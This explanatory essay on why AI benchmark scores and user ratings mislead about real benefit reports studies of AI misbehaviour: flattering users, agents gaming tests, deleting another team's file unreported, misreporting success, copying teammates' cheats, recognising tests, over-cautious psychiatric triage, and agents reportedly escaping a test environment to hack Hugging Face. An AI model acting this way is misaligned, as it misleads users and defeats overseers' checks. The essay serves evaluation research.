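Suppose a user has a bad business plan. Answer A praises it, answer B explains the problem, and people choose A 60% of the time. The difference in r is ln(0.6 / 0.4), or 0.405. If the model was equally likely to give either answer before training and β is 0.1, the odds of A after training are e^4.05, about 57 to 1, so the model praises the plan 98% of the time. Real training never fits one question this closely, but the example shows how a slight preference among raters can make a model strongly favor one answer.

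Something like this happened to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model. OpenAI released an update on 25 April 2025, and users soon posted examples of the chatbot praising terrible ideas and endorsing their anger or delusions. OpenAI began withdrawing the update on 28 April. It explained in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) that the update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI thought this had weakened the main reward, which had been limiting flattery. The update had done well in the company's standard tests, and users in a small live trial seemed to like it. Some expert testers had said the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no test for flattery and released the update anyway.

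The live trial is the most instructive part because it involved real users and still did not reveal the problem. It measured whether people liked the answers, which was close to what the training had rewarded. User satisfaction was similarly misleading in the British trial of medical advice.

Later experiments suggest that this is a general weakness of approval as a measure. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) found in *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* that 11 leading models endorsed users' actions about 50% more often than people did. In two experiments with 1,604 participants, people who discussed a personal conflict with a flattering model became more convinced that they were right and less willing to repair the relationship. They also rated the flattering answers as better and were more willing to use the model again. Training on those ratings would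 therefore have made the advice worse.

Flattery is still a problem in language models. *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, the security startup Gray Swan's public record of safety tests, gives Google's Gemini 4 Hydrogen, released in November 2026, a rate of 17.0% on its flattery benchmark. This is one of the few published checks on the problem, and it deserves more weight than a general measure of user satisfaction for a reader who plans to ask a model for honest criticism.

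### Agents that exploit the scoring rule

Developers also train models with automatic checks, for example by rewarding them for writing code that passes its tests. An AI agent, which can edit files and run programs, may then find a way to pass the check without doing the work, which researchers call reward hacking.

Gray Swan measures how often agents cheat in 25 scenarios, which it keeps private so that developers can't train on them (Faisal, 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*). The scenarios cover 11 environments, and each variant runs five times. Cheating includes tampering with the scorer, reaching a goal in a way that undermines it, and crossing a boundary. In one scenario, an agent had to free up space in storage shared by several teams. It deleted a large file that another team was still using and finished without reporting this.

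The table gives the December 2026 rates for seven of the 20 models. The figures for Claude, Grok and Gemini 3.8 come from InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026), a Ukrainian report on the results.

| Model | Share of runs in which the agent cheated |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra (OpenAI) | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol (OpenAI) | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 (Anthropic) | 4.1% |
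| Gemini 4 Neon (Google) | 8.0% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen (Google) | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 (SpaceXAI) | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash (Google) | 62.8% |

The spread is the most useful finding because it shows that a capable model doesn't have to cheat often. The rates don't predict how often models will cheat in everyday work, since a scenario has to offer a way to cheat and many ordinary tasks may not. *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* (Zhang, 2026) examined 8,600 real coding sessions and found that agents seriously misrepresented their success in about 2% of them. One agent said it had converted a set of tests after deleting one it couldn't convert. That study used different models and a narrower definition than Gray Swan, so its 2% figure and Gray Swan's higher ones could both be right.

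Cheating can also distort benchmark scores. NIST reviewed records of agents taking benchmarks and confirmed cases in which they had used information that would not be available in the real setting the test was meant to copy. Suppose one model passes 80% of tasks but cheats on 8%, and another passes 77% and cheats on 1%. If every cheat counted as a pass, the first model solved 72% honestly and the second 76%, so the second should rank higher. Evaluators therefore need to read the agents' records as well as the scores. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) uses another language model to read them and warns that this model may miss some cases.

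### Restating the goal

The manufacturer of the hospital's cost program had to choose a new target and retrain it before it could look for illness instead. A person using a language model can say what they want, such as a list of the plan's weaknesses or code that follows the project's conventions. METR thinks better instructions could resolve many of the maintainers' complaints, and nothing in its review suggests otherwise. In this respect, the earlier failures make the outlook for language models seem worse than it is.

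But a model may not follow the instruction. AISI's definition of cheating includes actions that the rules explicitly prohibit. According to *最新安全评估报告* (茄子, 2026), a Chinese report on AISI's cybersecurity tests, all five models tried to cheat, at rates from 7.8% of runs for Claude Mythos Preview to 14.1% for GPT-5.4. Asking the models afterwards was not a reliable check, because they did not always admit to cheating. Zhang describes agents that reasoned they shouldn't disable a test and then disabled it anyway.

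Users can forbid only the cheats they have thought of. *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (Efroni, 2026) tests this situation by planting loopholes in coding tasks and varying how much the instructions reveal about them. A program can then detect when an agent uses a loophole. An instruction that prevents only the cheats it names would be of limited use to most people, and even less use where several agents work together, since Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, found that agents copy one another's cheats.

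An agent with access to its tests can alter them, whereas the cost program could misjudge a patient but couldn't change the bills to match its forecast. InternetUA reports that in July 2026 a group of OpenAI agents broke out of a test environment and hacked the AI company Hugging Face while looking for the answers to a cybersecurity evaluation. Anyone who relies on an automatic check should therefore keep it where the agent can't change it, and run it again after the agent has finished. There is usually no such check for advice, so a user who wants an honest opinion of a business plan may do better to present it as somebody else's.

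## How language models differ from the earlier systems

The hospital program that predicted costs did only one job, so when its target turned out to be a poor one, the hospital couldn't use it for other work while the manufacturer fixed it. A language model can do many jobs, so somebody who gets a flattering answer about a business plan can still use the same chatbot to translate a letter. This and several other differences affect all five checks. Some of these differences make the earlier failures too pessimistic a guide to language models. Others lead to failures that a sepsis alarm or an X-ray network could not have had, so a reader who knew only the earlier cases would not think to look for them.

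### One model with many uses

Suppose a new AI system has a 30% chance of being useful for any given task. A system built for one task then has a 70% chance of failing. But if someone tries a chatbot on ten tasks, and success on one is independent of success on the others, the chance that it is useful for at least one is 1 − 0.7¹⁰, or 97%. That person will probably keep using the chatbot even if it failed on seven of the ten, so its popularity is a poor measure of how well it does any one task. Because one useful task can be enough to keep a user, past failures of single-task products are also a poor guide to whether a language model will find users.

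Scientists appear to sort their tasks this way. Codreanu, Imas and colleagues (2026), in *AI in Science*, analysed 15 million interactions with Google's Gemini, listed more than 2,600 specialised AI models and surveyed over 600 scientists. General models mostly helped with analysis, coding and manuscripts, while specialised models made predictions within a particular field, such as the structure of a protein. Liao, Shan and Chatterji (2026), in *Science at the Frontier*, studied 1,819 scientists who use ChatGPT and found that reading and writing made up over half of the average scientist's scientific messages.

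The same freedom lets people rely on a model for uses nobody has tested. A hospital had to buy the sepsis alarm before nurses could act on it, but *I Just Don't Want to Be a Burden* (2026) points out that people discuss their mental health with chatbots they already use for everyday questions, without ever choosing a mental-health tool. Trials of purpose-built tools don't cover these general-purpose chatbots. *Artificial intelligence (AI) chatbot reduced depression, anxiety, and eating disorder risk symptoms* (Xi, 2026) summarises one such trial, in which users' symptoms improved more than those of people on a waiting list. This is good evidence that the chatbot in the trial helps more than waiting, but only a weak reason to expect the same from a general-purpose model.

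### Findings that go out of date

Epic took four years to replace its first sepsis model, so hospitals had time to act on the Michigan results while they still applied. Language models change much faster. In March 2026, Weilnhammer, Luettgau and colleagues tested how well 15 chatbots judge the urgency of psychiatric problems (*Single-turn emergency psychiatric triage across 15 frontier AI chatbots*, 2026). When they returned in August to fill in a few missing answers, the service they had used no longer offered two of the models, Grok-3 and Grok-4.

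A bad result for a retired model is weak evidence about its successor, so old failures can make current models look worse than they are. Good results also go out of date. The 15 models included an older and a newer version from each of four families, and the newer versions were not reliably better.

| Family | Change in overall accuracy | Change in share of emergencies recognised |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet | −5.4 points | +7.1 points |
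| Gemini Pro | +25.0 points | −3.6 points |
| GPT-5 | −2.7 points | 0.0 points |
| Grok | +6.8 points | +4.2 points |

The changes in the last column are tiny. The test had 28 emergencies, so each case is worth 3.6 percentage points, which means Gemini Pro missed one more emergency and Claude Sonnet two fewer. These changes don't suggest that the newer models were worse at recognising emergencies, but they also don't support the usual assumption that a new release has fixed the problem. The April 2025 update to GPT-4o, which made it more flattering, is a clearer warning because it made an existing product worse without users choosing a new model.

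Findings about people probably stay true longer than findings about models. The error rates of the three models in the British trial of medical advice are out of date, but people will still leave out facts that seem irrelevant to them. When reading an old study, it therefore helps to know whether a failure came from the model or its user.

### Chatbots that err on the side of caution

Developers also train models to avoid faults that have drawn criticism, and this can go too far. The psychiatric test may be an example. It had 112 cases, 28 at each of four levels of urgency. GPT-5.4 wrote the cases, a psychiatrist checked every one, and 50 clinicians rated them independently. For each case, the chatbot received all the relevant facts in a single message and chose one level.

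| Correct level of care | Chatbots chose it | Too urgent | Not urgent enough |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-care or routine appointment | 46.2% | 53.8% | |
| Assessment within a week | 19.6% | 80.4% | 0% |
| Assessment within 24–48 hours | 52.4% | 47.6% | 0% |
| Immediate assessment | 94.4% | | 5.5% |

Of the 786 wrong answers, 763 were too urgent. In the other 23, the chatbots missed an emergency, out of 415 emergencies in total, but still recommended an assessment within 24 to 48 hours. The true rate of missed emergencies is uncertain (95% confidence interval 1.8% to 15.9%) because the same few cases recur across all 15 chatbots. When chatbots missed an emergency, they often mentioned that the person was deteriorating badly but gave the absence of suicidal intent or violence as a reason to wait.

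Too much caution would give emergency services more work and might lead users to ignore the advice. Suppose that among 1,000 users, 140 need an assessment within two days and 10 need one immediately. At these rates, the chatbots would send about 67 of the first group and 9 of the second for immediate assessment, not counting anyone with a milder problem.

This fault may be easier to correct than a lack of medical knowledge. The chatbots ranked the cases by urgency in much the same order and differed mainly in where they drew the lines between levels. Weilnhammer and colleagues fitted a simple relabelling rule to each chatbot, which might change some "within 24–48 hours" answers to "within a week". Accuracy rose without an increase in missed emergencies, but the researchers tried the rules only on reworded versions of the same cases.

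Nobody has shown that training caused the excess caution. Weilnhammer and colleagues suggest training as one possible cause and the many stories of mental decline in the training text as another. ChatGPT Health, by contrast, was not cautious enough on about half of the emergencies in the Mount Sinai test. Both studies used four-level scales but tested different cases, so someone who read only one could easily draw the wrong conclusion about chatbots in general.

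### Field evidence from customer support

Because the list covers only failures, it should be compared with studies of language models that helped people at work. The best known is *Generative AI at Work* (Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond, 2023). An American software company gave its customer-support staff a tool based on GPT-3, a predecessor of the models behind ChatGPT. During chats, the tool suggested replies that staff could use or ignore. They resolved 15% more problems per hour when they had the tool.

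Managers decided who got the tool and when, and the workers who got it were already somewhat better. Before the tool arrived, they resolved 2.0 problems an hour, compared with 1.7 for workers who never got it. Brynjolfsson and colleagues estimated the gain at 23.9% when they adjusted only for time and location, and at 15.2% when they also compared each worker with their own earlier record and allowed for growing experience. The timing of the training sessions depended partly on when the two trainers were available, which makes the estimate more believable, but the study is still weaker evidence than a randomised trial.

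Alibaba, the Chinese online retailer, has since run such a trial. *Generative AI in Action* (Ni, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports that the company randomly gave about half of 5,940 recently hired support workers an assistant that diagnosed a customer's problem and proposed a solution.

| | American software company, 2020–21 | Alibaba, four weeks in 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Who got the tool | Managers decided | Chosen at random |
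| Length of a chat | 8.5% shorter | 1.1% shorter |
| Customer satisfaction | No real change | Ratings up 0.042 points on a five-point scale |
| Problems solved | Share resolved up 1.3 points, possibly by chance | No change in customers returning with the same problem |
| Most skilled workers | Small loss of quality | Lower ratings and more returning customers |

The Alibaba figures describe the effect of having access to the assistant, and workers used its suggestions in only about a quarter of their chats. The effect of using it must be larger:

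effect of use = effect of access / increase in use caused by access

Ni and colleagues estimate that full use would raise ratings by 0.184 points. Since 0.042 / 0.184 is 0.23, access must have raised use by about 23 percentage points. The calculation assumes that the assistant did not affect workers who ignored it, and Ni and colleagues found no sign that it did.

Customers were happier, but their problems were no more likely to stay solved. About 38% of chats led to another contact about the same problem within three days, with or without the assistant. Customers benefit from quicker, more pleasant chats, but a company that tracked only the ratings might have concluded that the assistant was solving more problems.

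The best workers did worse, apparently because the assistant did not fit the way they worked. Alibaba's staff handle nearly three chats at once, and the top fifth spent longer away from each chat when they used the assistant. Their customers were also more likely to get in touch again within ten minutes. An average gain can therefore hide a loss for some of the workers given the tool.

### Trials with patients

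Patients are closer to the general public than support staff are, and the results for them are less clear. *A prospective randomized study of patient-centered AI for clinical visit preparation* (2026) describes a trial that Google's health app offered to 5,960 American adults. Some used a plain chatbot, and others used one of two versions that guided them step by step in preparing for a doctor's appointment. People with the structured versions more often said they felt prepared and confident about what to ask. Clinicians judged all the chatbots similarly safe. The trial shows that good design helps, but everyone had a chatbot, so it did not test whether either kind is better than a list of questions on paper. Participants also answered the survey immediately after the conversation, before any of them had seen the doctor.

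*Directional AI Advice* (2026) reports an experiment in which patients were randomly assigned access to a chatbot. Access made no material difference to whether they kept appointments, bought their medication or completed tests. Patients with access were less satisfied overall, found communication with their doctors less smooth and were less inclined to follow medical advice. Being less inclined to follow advice could be harmful if the chatbot undermined good advice, or beneficial if it helped patients notice poor advice. *Directional AI Advice* does not assess which effect was larger.

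### How use and reported savings differ from benefit

Companies often adopt AI tools before anyone has measured the benefit. Alibaba gave the assistant to all its support staff the day after the trial ended. It did the same after a second trial in August 2024, in which AI agents handled some chats under workers' supervision (*Agentic AI and Human-in-the-Loop Interventions*, 2026). The company may have followed the results as they came in, but it can't have waited for a full analysis, so its decision to use the tools is weak evidence that they worked.

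Surveys come a little closer to measuring benefit by asking people how much time AI saves them. *AI and Time at Work* (Lazer, Uslu and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 38,375 American adults. Among workers, 45% used AI for their jobs at least once a month. This includes 33% who said it saved them an hour or more a week and 12%, about a quarter of the users, who did not. The 9% of workers who reported saving eight hours or more accounted for over half of all the time saved, so an average saving would describe very few of these people.

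Codreanu and colleagues surveyed scientists, who said AI saved them nearly seven hours a week on average. These estimates may be unreliable, as programmers' estimates of time saved were in METR's experiments. Hall notes in *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments* that the scientists came from online panels, which may attract frequent AI users. Of those who saved time, 46% spent more than a quarter of that time checking the AI's output. Unless the original estimate already allowed for checking, a scientist who saves seven hours and spends a quarter of them checking has 5¼ hours left.

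Saving scientists time also doesn't lead directly to more discoveries. About 41% of the scientists said their backlog of untested hypotheses had grown, while about a quarter said it had shrunk. If a laboratory can run only ten experiments a month, a model that doubles the number of ideas will mostly lengthen the queue of ideas to test, though scientists may be able to pick better ones from it. Mathematics has no such queue when a computer can check each proof, which helps explain why AI has advanced that field faster than biology.

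### Forecasts that were too low

Anyone who expected slow progress because of the earlier failures would have forecast badly. *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026) compares 18 months of forecasts with what happened. In August 2025, Todd predicted that AI would score 32% on FrontierMath, a benchmark of very hard mathematics problems, by the end of 2026. His forecast was higher than most, but the best score was 94% by September. Superforecasters, who have an excellent record of predicting world events, expected OpenAI and Anthropic to have combined annual revenue of $90 billion by the end of 2026, and the companies reached $100 billion in July. In a December 2024 survey, the median AI researcher expected AI to solve a mathematical problem of the Millennium Prize class in about 2054. In November 2026, the Lean and Mathlib communities, whose software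 checks proofs step by step, certified a proof of one such problem, the Riemann Hypothesis (*Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis*). The proof was found with Claude, Anthropic's AI.

Forecasts over a shorter period were more accurate. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* found that median forecasts for 2025 were mostly close. Forecasters expected 40% on FrontierMath, and the best score was 40.7%. They were furthest off on the cybersecurity benchmark Cybench, where they expected 62% and the best score was 82%. Whether "almost everyone" in Todd's title is accurate therefore depends on which forecasters and benchmarks one counts, but the large errors in both comparisons were underestimates.

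All these forecasts concern benchmark scores or money, so they don't contradict the lesson of the earlier failures, that a high score may not lead to the expected benefit. Todd notes that most forecasters correctly expected no large effects on economic growth or employment by now. Revenue is better evidence of benefit than a score, since people rarely keep paying for something useless. But we can't tell from a company's revenue which of its model's uses people are paying for, or whether the model's medical advice is good.

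### Wrong answers that read like right ones

The Thai eye-screening system rejected photographs it couldn't grade, so the nurses at least knew they had no result. A language model that lacks a fact can make up a plausible one, in the same fluent prose as its correct answers. The lawyers who relied on six court opinions invented by a language model had no warning in the text itself.

Artificial Analysis, a firm that tests AI models, measures how often models guess on questions they cannot answer correctly. Its *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (November 2026) reports a rate of 59% for GPT-6.2 Astra at its maximum effort setting. The firm's *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (October 2026) reports 4% for Google's Gemini 4 Argon. Frequent guessing is therefore avoidable in language models, and a buyer can choose a model that rarely guesses.

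An accuracy score hides this difference. If a model answers a share a of all questions correctly and guesses wrongly on a share g of the rest, then

share of its answers that are wrong = (1 − a)g / (a + (1 − a)g)

A model with a hypothetical accuracy of 70% that guesses at the 59% rate gives wrong answers to 17.7% of the questions (0.30 × 0.59), which make up 20% of the answers it gives. A model with a hypothetical accuracy of 60% that guesses at the 4% rate is wrong in under 3% of its answers. The first would rank higher on an ordinary benchmark and would be the better choice for someone who can check every answer, such as a programmer who runs the code. The second would be safer for someone who can't check, as is usually the case for a person asking about a drug or a legal deadline.

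Asking the model how sure it is may not help. Weilnhammer and colleagues had the chatbots rate their own confidence, and 95.6% of the ratings were "high", including those for all 23 missed emergencies. A hospital could compare many earlier systems' risk scores with what happened to its patients, but it would learn little from doing the same with confidence ratings that barely vary.

### Harm that builds up over a conversation

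An X-ray network processes each image separately, so a mistake about one patient does not affect the next. A chatbot's reply depends on everything earlier in the conversation, including the user's mistaken beliefs and the chatbot's own agreement with them. Its replies to someone who is becoming delusional may therefore drift further from reality than its reply to a single question would.

Even without such drift, small risks add up over many replies. If each of a chatbot's replies has a 1 in 1,000 chance of being seriously harmful, and the replies are independent, the chance of at least one harmful reply in 1,000 is 1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 63%. The same chatbot would score 99.9% on a benchmark of single questions. The real danger is probably higher for a vulnerable person, because one harmful reply can make the next more likely. It is probably lower for most other people, who would recognise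 a bad reply and ignore it.

Courts will now examine claims that such harm has occurred. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Tech Policy Press, October 2026) reports that eight US state attorneys general sued the company on 14 October, after Florida sued in June. They allege that OpenAI presented ChatGPT as safe, particularly for children, when it was not. They also allege that the chatbot encouraged delusions, gave dangerous medical advice, and assisted or failed to discourage suicide and violence. OpenAI says it has built "industry-leading age-specific protections" and wants to work with the states on industry-wide policies.

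Even if a court accepts all of these allegations, they won't show how often a chatbot contributes to deaths or delusions, or how many people it talks out of harming themselves. The psychiatric test can't show this either, because each chatbot received one complete message and the researchers studied no patients.

Researchers can run experiments that last for weeks. *AI emotional support is better only when chosen* (2026) describes a 28-day experiment in which participants talked to ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day, on topics that the researchers partly assigned. It reports that emotional support from AI shifted people's preferences even when they had not chosen it. This finding is a reason to study prolonged use more closely, but five minutes a day on a set topic is very different from the use described in the lawsuits. Researchers also can't ethically assign people in a crisis to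 hours of conversation with a chatbot that might harm them. Evidence on the worst cases will probably have to come from companies' records, which outsiders can rarely examine.

### Models that recognise a test

The pneumonia network could do well in testing and badly afterwards only by relying on a cue that was missing from the new images. Language models process text, and the text of a test often looks like a test. It may be unusually tidy, list four options or describe a situation that would be an odd coincidence in real life. If a model has learned to behave more carefully when it sees these signs, its score will overstate how carefully it behaves elsewhere. Adding more questions of the same kind would make the score more precise but would not correct this error.

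A partial check is to remove the signs and see if the behaviour changes. Weilnhammer and colleagues did something similar, for a different reason, when they repeated their test with instructions that omitted the four levels and didn't mention psychiatric triage. The chatbots recognised 96.2% of emergencies, compared with 94.4% before, and still recommended overly urgent care far more often than care that wasn't urgent enough. This makes it less likely that the original instructions produced their caution. It doesn't rule out recognition, though, because the messages had a median length of 564 words and contained every relevant fact, which few real messages do. Records of ordinary use, where users have agreed to share them, are a better comparison.

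### Agents that copy one another's cheats

Two hospitals could run the same sepsis model without either copy affecting the other. But AI agents increasingly work in teams and read one another's output, so one agent's bad behaviour can spread. Vaid studied this in 17 experiments with about 20,000 agents. The agents had to solve programming problems in which one of the tests was faulty. Correct code always failed that test, and the only way to pass it was to use a cheat that the instructions prohibited. An honest agent could still submit correct code or report the fault.

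When GPT-5.6 Luna agents worked alone, 7% cheated. When a shared record showed that a teammate had cheated and that the system had accepted the work, 94% cheated. A test of single agents would therefore have greatly underestimated how often the same model cheats in such a team.

Part of the effect came from the instructions. In the first round, before there was anything to copy, 33% of the agents in teams cheated. Vaid traced this to one sentence saying that code that passes the visible tests is accepted. Lone agents that received that sentence cheated in 30 of 68 cases, compared with 4 of 68 for agents in teams that had an empty record and did not receive it. Someone setting up a team of agents could easily write such a sentence without meaning to invite cheating.

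Catching cheats did not reliably stop other agents from cheating. In one experiment, an AI reviewer rejected 171 of 172 cheats, but 59 of 172 agents that then saw a cheat in the record cheated too. Vaid offers two explanations. Agents may treat an accepted cheat as permission, which would explain why they copied it more often when the record labelled it "accepted". A cheat also supplies working code for a test that legitimate code can't pass, which would explain why many agents copied it even when the label was "rejected". If the second explanation is right, removing a rejected cheat from the record would be safer than leaving it there with a label.

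Warnings from honest agents worked better when they came early. With one cheater on the team and no warning, 61 of 80 agents cheated. One message that named the faulty test and repeated the rule reduced this to 12, and a second message reduced it to 2. But once the cheat was on record as accepted, 82% of agents cheated despite a warning.

The problem varies between models and tasks. Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it could see an accepted cheat, though Vaid cites another team that found an earlier Claude model copying cheats far more often than a GPT model. In networks of 256 agents, cheating on one problem rose from 11% to 30% in three rounds, while on a second problem none of the 3,055 agents cheated. Vaid planted the first cheat in most experiments, and every task involved code with a faulty test, so the 94% can't be used to predict how agents that book travel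 or sort invoices will behave.

This concern applies to a company that assigns a team of agents to a project, but not to someone who asks a single chatbot a question. The company should test the whole team, because a benchmark score for one agent won't be enough. The test should be a task with an impossible requirement, and the company should count how many agents report the problem.

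## Estimating the benefit to users from a benchmark score

A company can test its own team of agents, but someone choosing a chatbot usually has only a published score and whatever the five checks have turned up. A short formula can combine these into an estimate for the benefit claim, that people end up better off with the model than with their usual means. It uses four shares:

- c: the share of conversations in which a correct answer appears
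- u: the share of those conversations in which the user adopts it
- r: the share of the remaining users, whose conversations contain no correct answer, who are right anyway
- b: the share of people who are right by their usual means

expected benefit = cu + (1 − c)r − b

The formula treats anyone who gets a correct answer and doesn't adopt it as wrong, so it suits problems with one right answer.

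Suppose c = 0.70, u = 0.50, r = 0.10 and b = 0.45. (The first two values are invented, but close to what the British trial of medical advice found.) Then 38% of users are right with the model (0.35 + 0.03) and 45% are right without it, a loss of 7 points. If a better model raises c to 0.73, about 39% are right and the loss is still 6 points. If the developer instead makes the main recommendation harder to overlook and u rises to 0.80, 59% are right, a gain of 14 points.

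Each point added to c raises the benefit by u − r points, here 0.4, while each point added to u raises it by c points, here 0.7. Even a model that was always correct would produce a gain of only 5 points if half its users ignored it. If c were 0.40 and u were 0.95, however, improving the model would help more than improving the way it presents its answers.

### Which check informs each number

A benchmark score is mainly useful for estimating c, but it usually needs to be lowered first to account for shortcuts, differences between test questions and real messages, and answers that count as correct but wouldn't help anyone.

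The workflow check helps estimate u. The human baseline check gives an estimate of b, provided it compares the model with what these particular users would otherwise do. The value of r is the hardest to guess. It is probably lower than b, because problems the model gets wrong may also be hard for people, and because a confident wrong answer can lead someone to abandon a right one.

A reader who is unsure of a number can try a range of values. In the first example, the model helps by 3 points if b is 0.35 and harms by 17 points if b is 0.55, so finding out how well people manage now could matter more than another benchmark result.

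### What the formula leaves out

The formula counts every error equally, so a model that spares ten people a needless trip to the doctor but misses one heart attack shows a net benefit of nine. The formula also ignores time, so a model that doubles the time a task takes can look harmless.

Averages can hide losses for some users, as they did for Alibaba's best support staff. If u is 0.80 for half the users and 0.20 for the other half, the average is still 0.50 and the average loss is still 7 points, but the first half gain 14 points and the second half lose 28. With practice, users may also learn which answers to trust, or they may stop checking.

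### AI Consult in Nairobi

Penda Health, a network of low-cost clinics in and around Nairobi, has used a language model in enough visits to test some of this reasoning. Most of its patients see a clinical officer, who has three years of training and a year's internship. During a visit, Penda's AI Consult tool sends the officer's notes to GPT-4o and shows a green, yellow or red signal. Green means no concerns, and yellow means there is advice the officer can choose to read. Red is a warning the officer must acknowledge before continuing, but the officer still makes every decision.

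*AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) studied 15 clinics from January to April 2025. Penda had randomly chosen half the clinicians at each clinic to have the tool. The study covered 57 clinicians with the tool and 49 without it. (The paper gives a total of 39,849 visits, but its two groups add up to 39,579.) A panel of 108 doctors, who did not know which visits involved the tool, rated the notes from 5,666 visits. A rating of 1 or 2 out of 5 counted as an error.

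The paper reports the relative reductions in errors and the number of visits needed to avoid one error, so we can work out the error rates. Avoiding one treatment error per 13.9 visits is a drop of 7.2 percentage points. If that is 12.7% of the original rate, the original rate was 57%.

| Kind of error | Without the tool, from March | With the tool, from March | Relative reduction, from March | Relative reduction, first month |
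|---|---|---|---|---|
| Taking the history | 28% | 19% | 31.8% | 16.7% |
| Ordering tests | 35% | 31% | 10.3% | 13.8% |
| Diagnosis | 35% | 29% | 16.0% | 6.4% |
| Treatment | 57% | 50% | 12.7% | 4.3% |

When Korom and colleagues accounted for each clinician seeing many patients, the reduction in testing errors could have been due to chance, but the other reductions were still unlikely to be. Two doctors rating the same visit often disagreed about whether it contained an error. Since the raters didn't know which clinicians had the tool, their disagreement is more likely to have obscured a real difference than to have created a false one.

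A more serious doubt is that part of the improvement may be better record-keeping, because the doctors saw only the notes, and clinicians with the tool wrote longer ones. But the doctors found inappropriate medication in 52.3% of visits with the tool and 59.4% without it, which is harder to explain by better notes alone. OpenAI, which makes GPT-4o, paid for the study and took part in the analysis.

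### What Penda changed before the errors fell

An earlier version of AI Consult worked only when a clinician clicked a button. Obong’o, Njenga and colleagues (2026) found in *Mixed-methods evaluation of clinician experiences and adoption patterns* that clinicians used it in 21.7% of 258,106 visits, although use rose from 4% to 47% over eight months. They often skipped it when a case looked familiar. When they rated its answers, 99.5% of the ratings were positive, but a developer who looked only at ratings would not have known how often clinicians didn't use it.

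Penda then rebuilt the tool to run automatically. One design checked the notes when the patient left for the pharmacy or laboratory, but by then the clinician had often explained the plan and found it awkward to change. Penda moved the check to when the clinician finished each part of the notes. It also relaxed the rules for red warnings, which had appeared too often when details of the patient's history were missing. After the launch, the tool slowed under heavy use, and engineers had to bring the average response time below three seconds.

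Even so, clinicians ignored many warnings. At first, 35–40% of visits ended with a red warning unresolved, whether or not the clinician had the tool. For clinicians without it, the software recorded warnings but didn't show them. Penda then arranged coaching by colleagues, asked clinicians to write their notes during the visit and showed them how they compared with their peers. The rate fell to 20% among clinicians with the tool and stayed at about 40% among the rest.

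The reductions in diagnostic and treatment errors grew over the same period, with the same underlying model, as the formula predicts when u rises and c changes little. The evidence is only suggestive, because the margins of error for the two periods overlap, the reduction in testing errors did not grow, and Penda was also improving the tool's instructions and speed.

### Working backwards from the result

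AI Consult checks decisions that clinicians have already made, so most of those who would have been right stay right. If the tool causes no new errors, the formula becomes

relative reduction in errors = share of errors flagged × share of flagged errors corrected

With coaching, clinicians left half as many warnings unresolved as the other group did, so the second share was perhaps 0.5. If so, a 12.7% reduction in treatment errors implies that the tool flagged about a quarter of all treatment errors. This estimate is rough because it ignores yellow signals and what clinicians learned over time.

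The estimate gives some reason to doubt the conclusion of OpenAI's *Pioneering an AI clinical copilot with Penda Health* (2025) that model performance "is no longer the limiting factor". Doctors found treatment errors in 33.6% of the visits in which the tool's final signal on treatment was green, or would have been if the clinician had had the tool. However, some of the warnings were missing because Penda had set the thresholds to avoid interrupting clinicians too often.

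The formula omits clinicians' time and anything they learn from the tool, but the study has figures on both. The median visit took 16.4 minutes with the tool and 13.0 without it. At 3.4 extra minutes per visit, clinicians spent about 48 extra minutes for each treatment error avoided. The share of visits in which the tool's first signal was red also fell from 45% to 35%, which suggests that clinicians were learning to avoid some mistakes by themselves.

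### A randomised trial of patients' recovery

Fewer errors in the notes do not necessarily mean healthier patients. *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial that randomly assigned 103 clinical officers at 16 Penda clinics to work with or without the tool. The trial enrolled 9,691 patients and counted treatment failures within 14 days, such as a return visit with unresolved symptoms, unplanned emergency care or death.

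Treatment failed for 2.2% of patients with the tool and 2.0% without it. After adjustment for differences between clinics and clinicians, the odds of failure were 23% lower with the tool (95% confidence interval 45% lower to 8% higher). The direction probably changed because the groups were spread unevenly across clinics. For example, one clinic supplied 585 patients without the tool and 90 with it. NPR's *This AI tool promises a 'second sight of eyes' to clinicians* (2026) describes a 23% decrease in treatment failures that was not statistically significant, but does not mention that the unadjusted failure rate was slightly higher with the tool.

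Expert doctors again gave better ratings to the diagnoses and treatment plans of clinicians who had the tool. The longer visits had disappeared, and the median visit lasted 11 minutes in both groups. The model cost about 4 cents per patient.

The trial was too small to settle whether the fall in errors helped patients. If treatment failures fell by 12.7%, in line with the earlier fall in treatment errors, the tool would prevent about 12 failures among its 4,693 patients, and chance could easily produce a difference of that size. Agweyu and colleagues had planned the trial to detect a halving of the failure rate. Detecting a 12.7% fall would take about 134,000 patients, by a standard calculation that uses their allowance for clustering. Bilal Mateen, a co-author, told NPR that detecting a meaningful difference would take 139,000.

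The trial does directly measure whether clinicians took the advice. Experts reviewed 1,000 red warnings and judged 918 of them mostly or definitely safe and appropriate. Clinicians followed 195 of the 1,000 fully and 573 partly, and did not follow the other 232. Depending on how many of the warnings they followed were among the 918 sound ones, they fully followed between 12% and 21% of the sound warnings and at least partly followed between 75% and 84%. An estimate of u therefore depends heavily on whether partly following the advice counts. The 918 also can't be used to estimate c, because a review of warnings can't include the errors that the tool failed to flag.

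### Why the public might gain less

Clinicians, not patients, used AI Consult. Vyonne Njeri, a clinical officer, told NPR about a four-month-old with a fever and a stuffy nose. AI Consult showed a yellow signal for the baby's fast heart rate, so she listened to his heart and heard a sign of a defect, which a specialist later confirmed. A parent who got the same advice from a chatbot would have had no stethoscope and no training in what to listen for.

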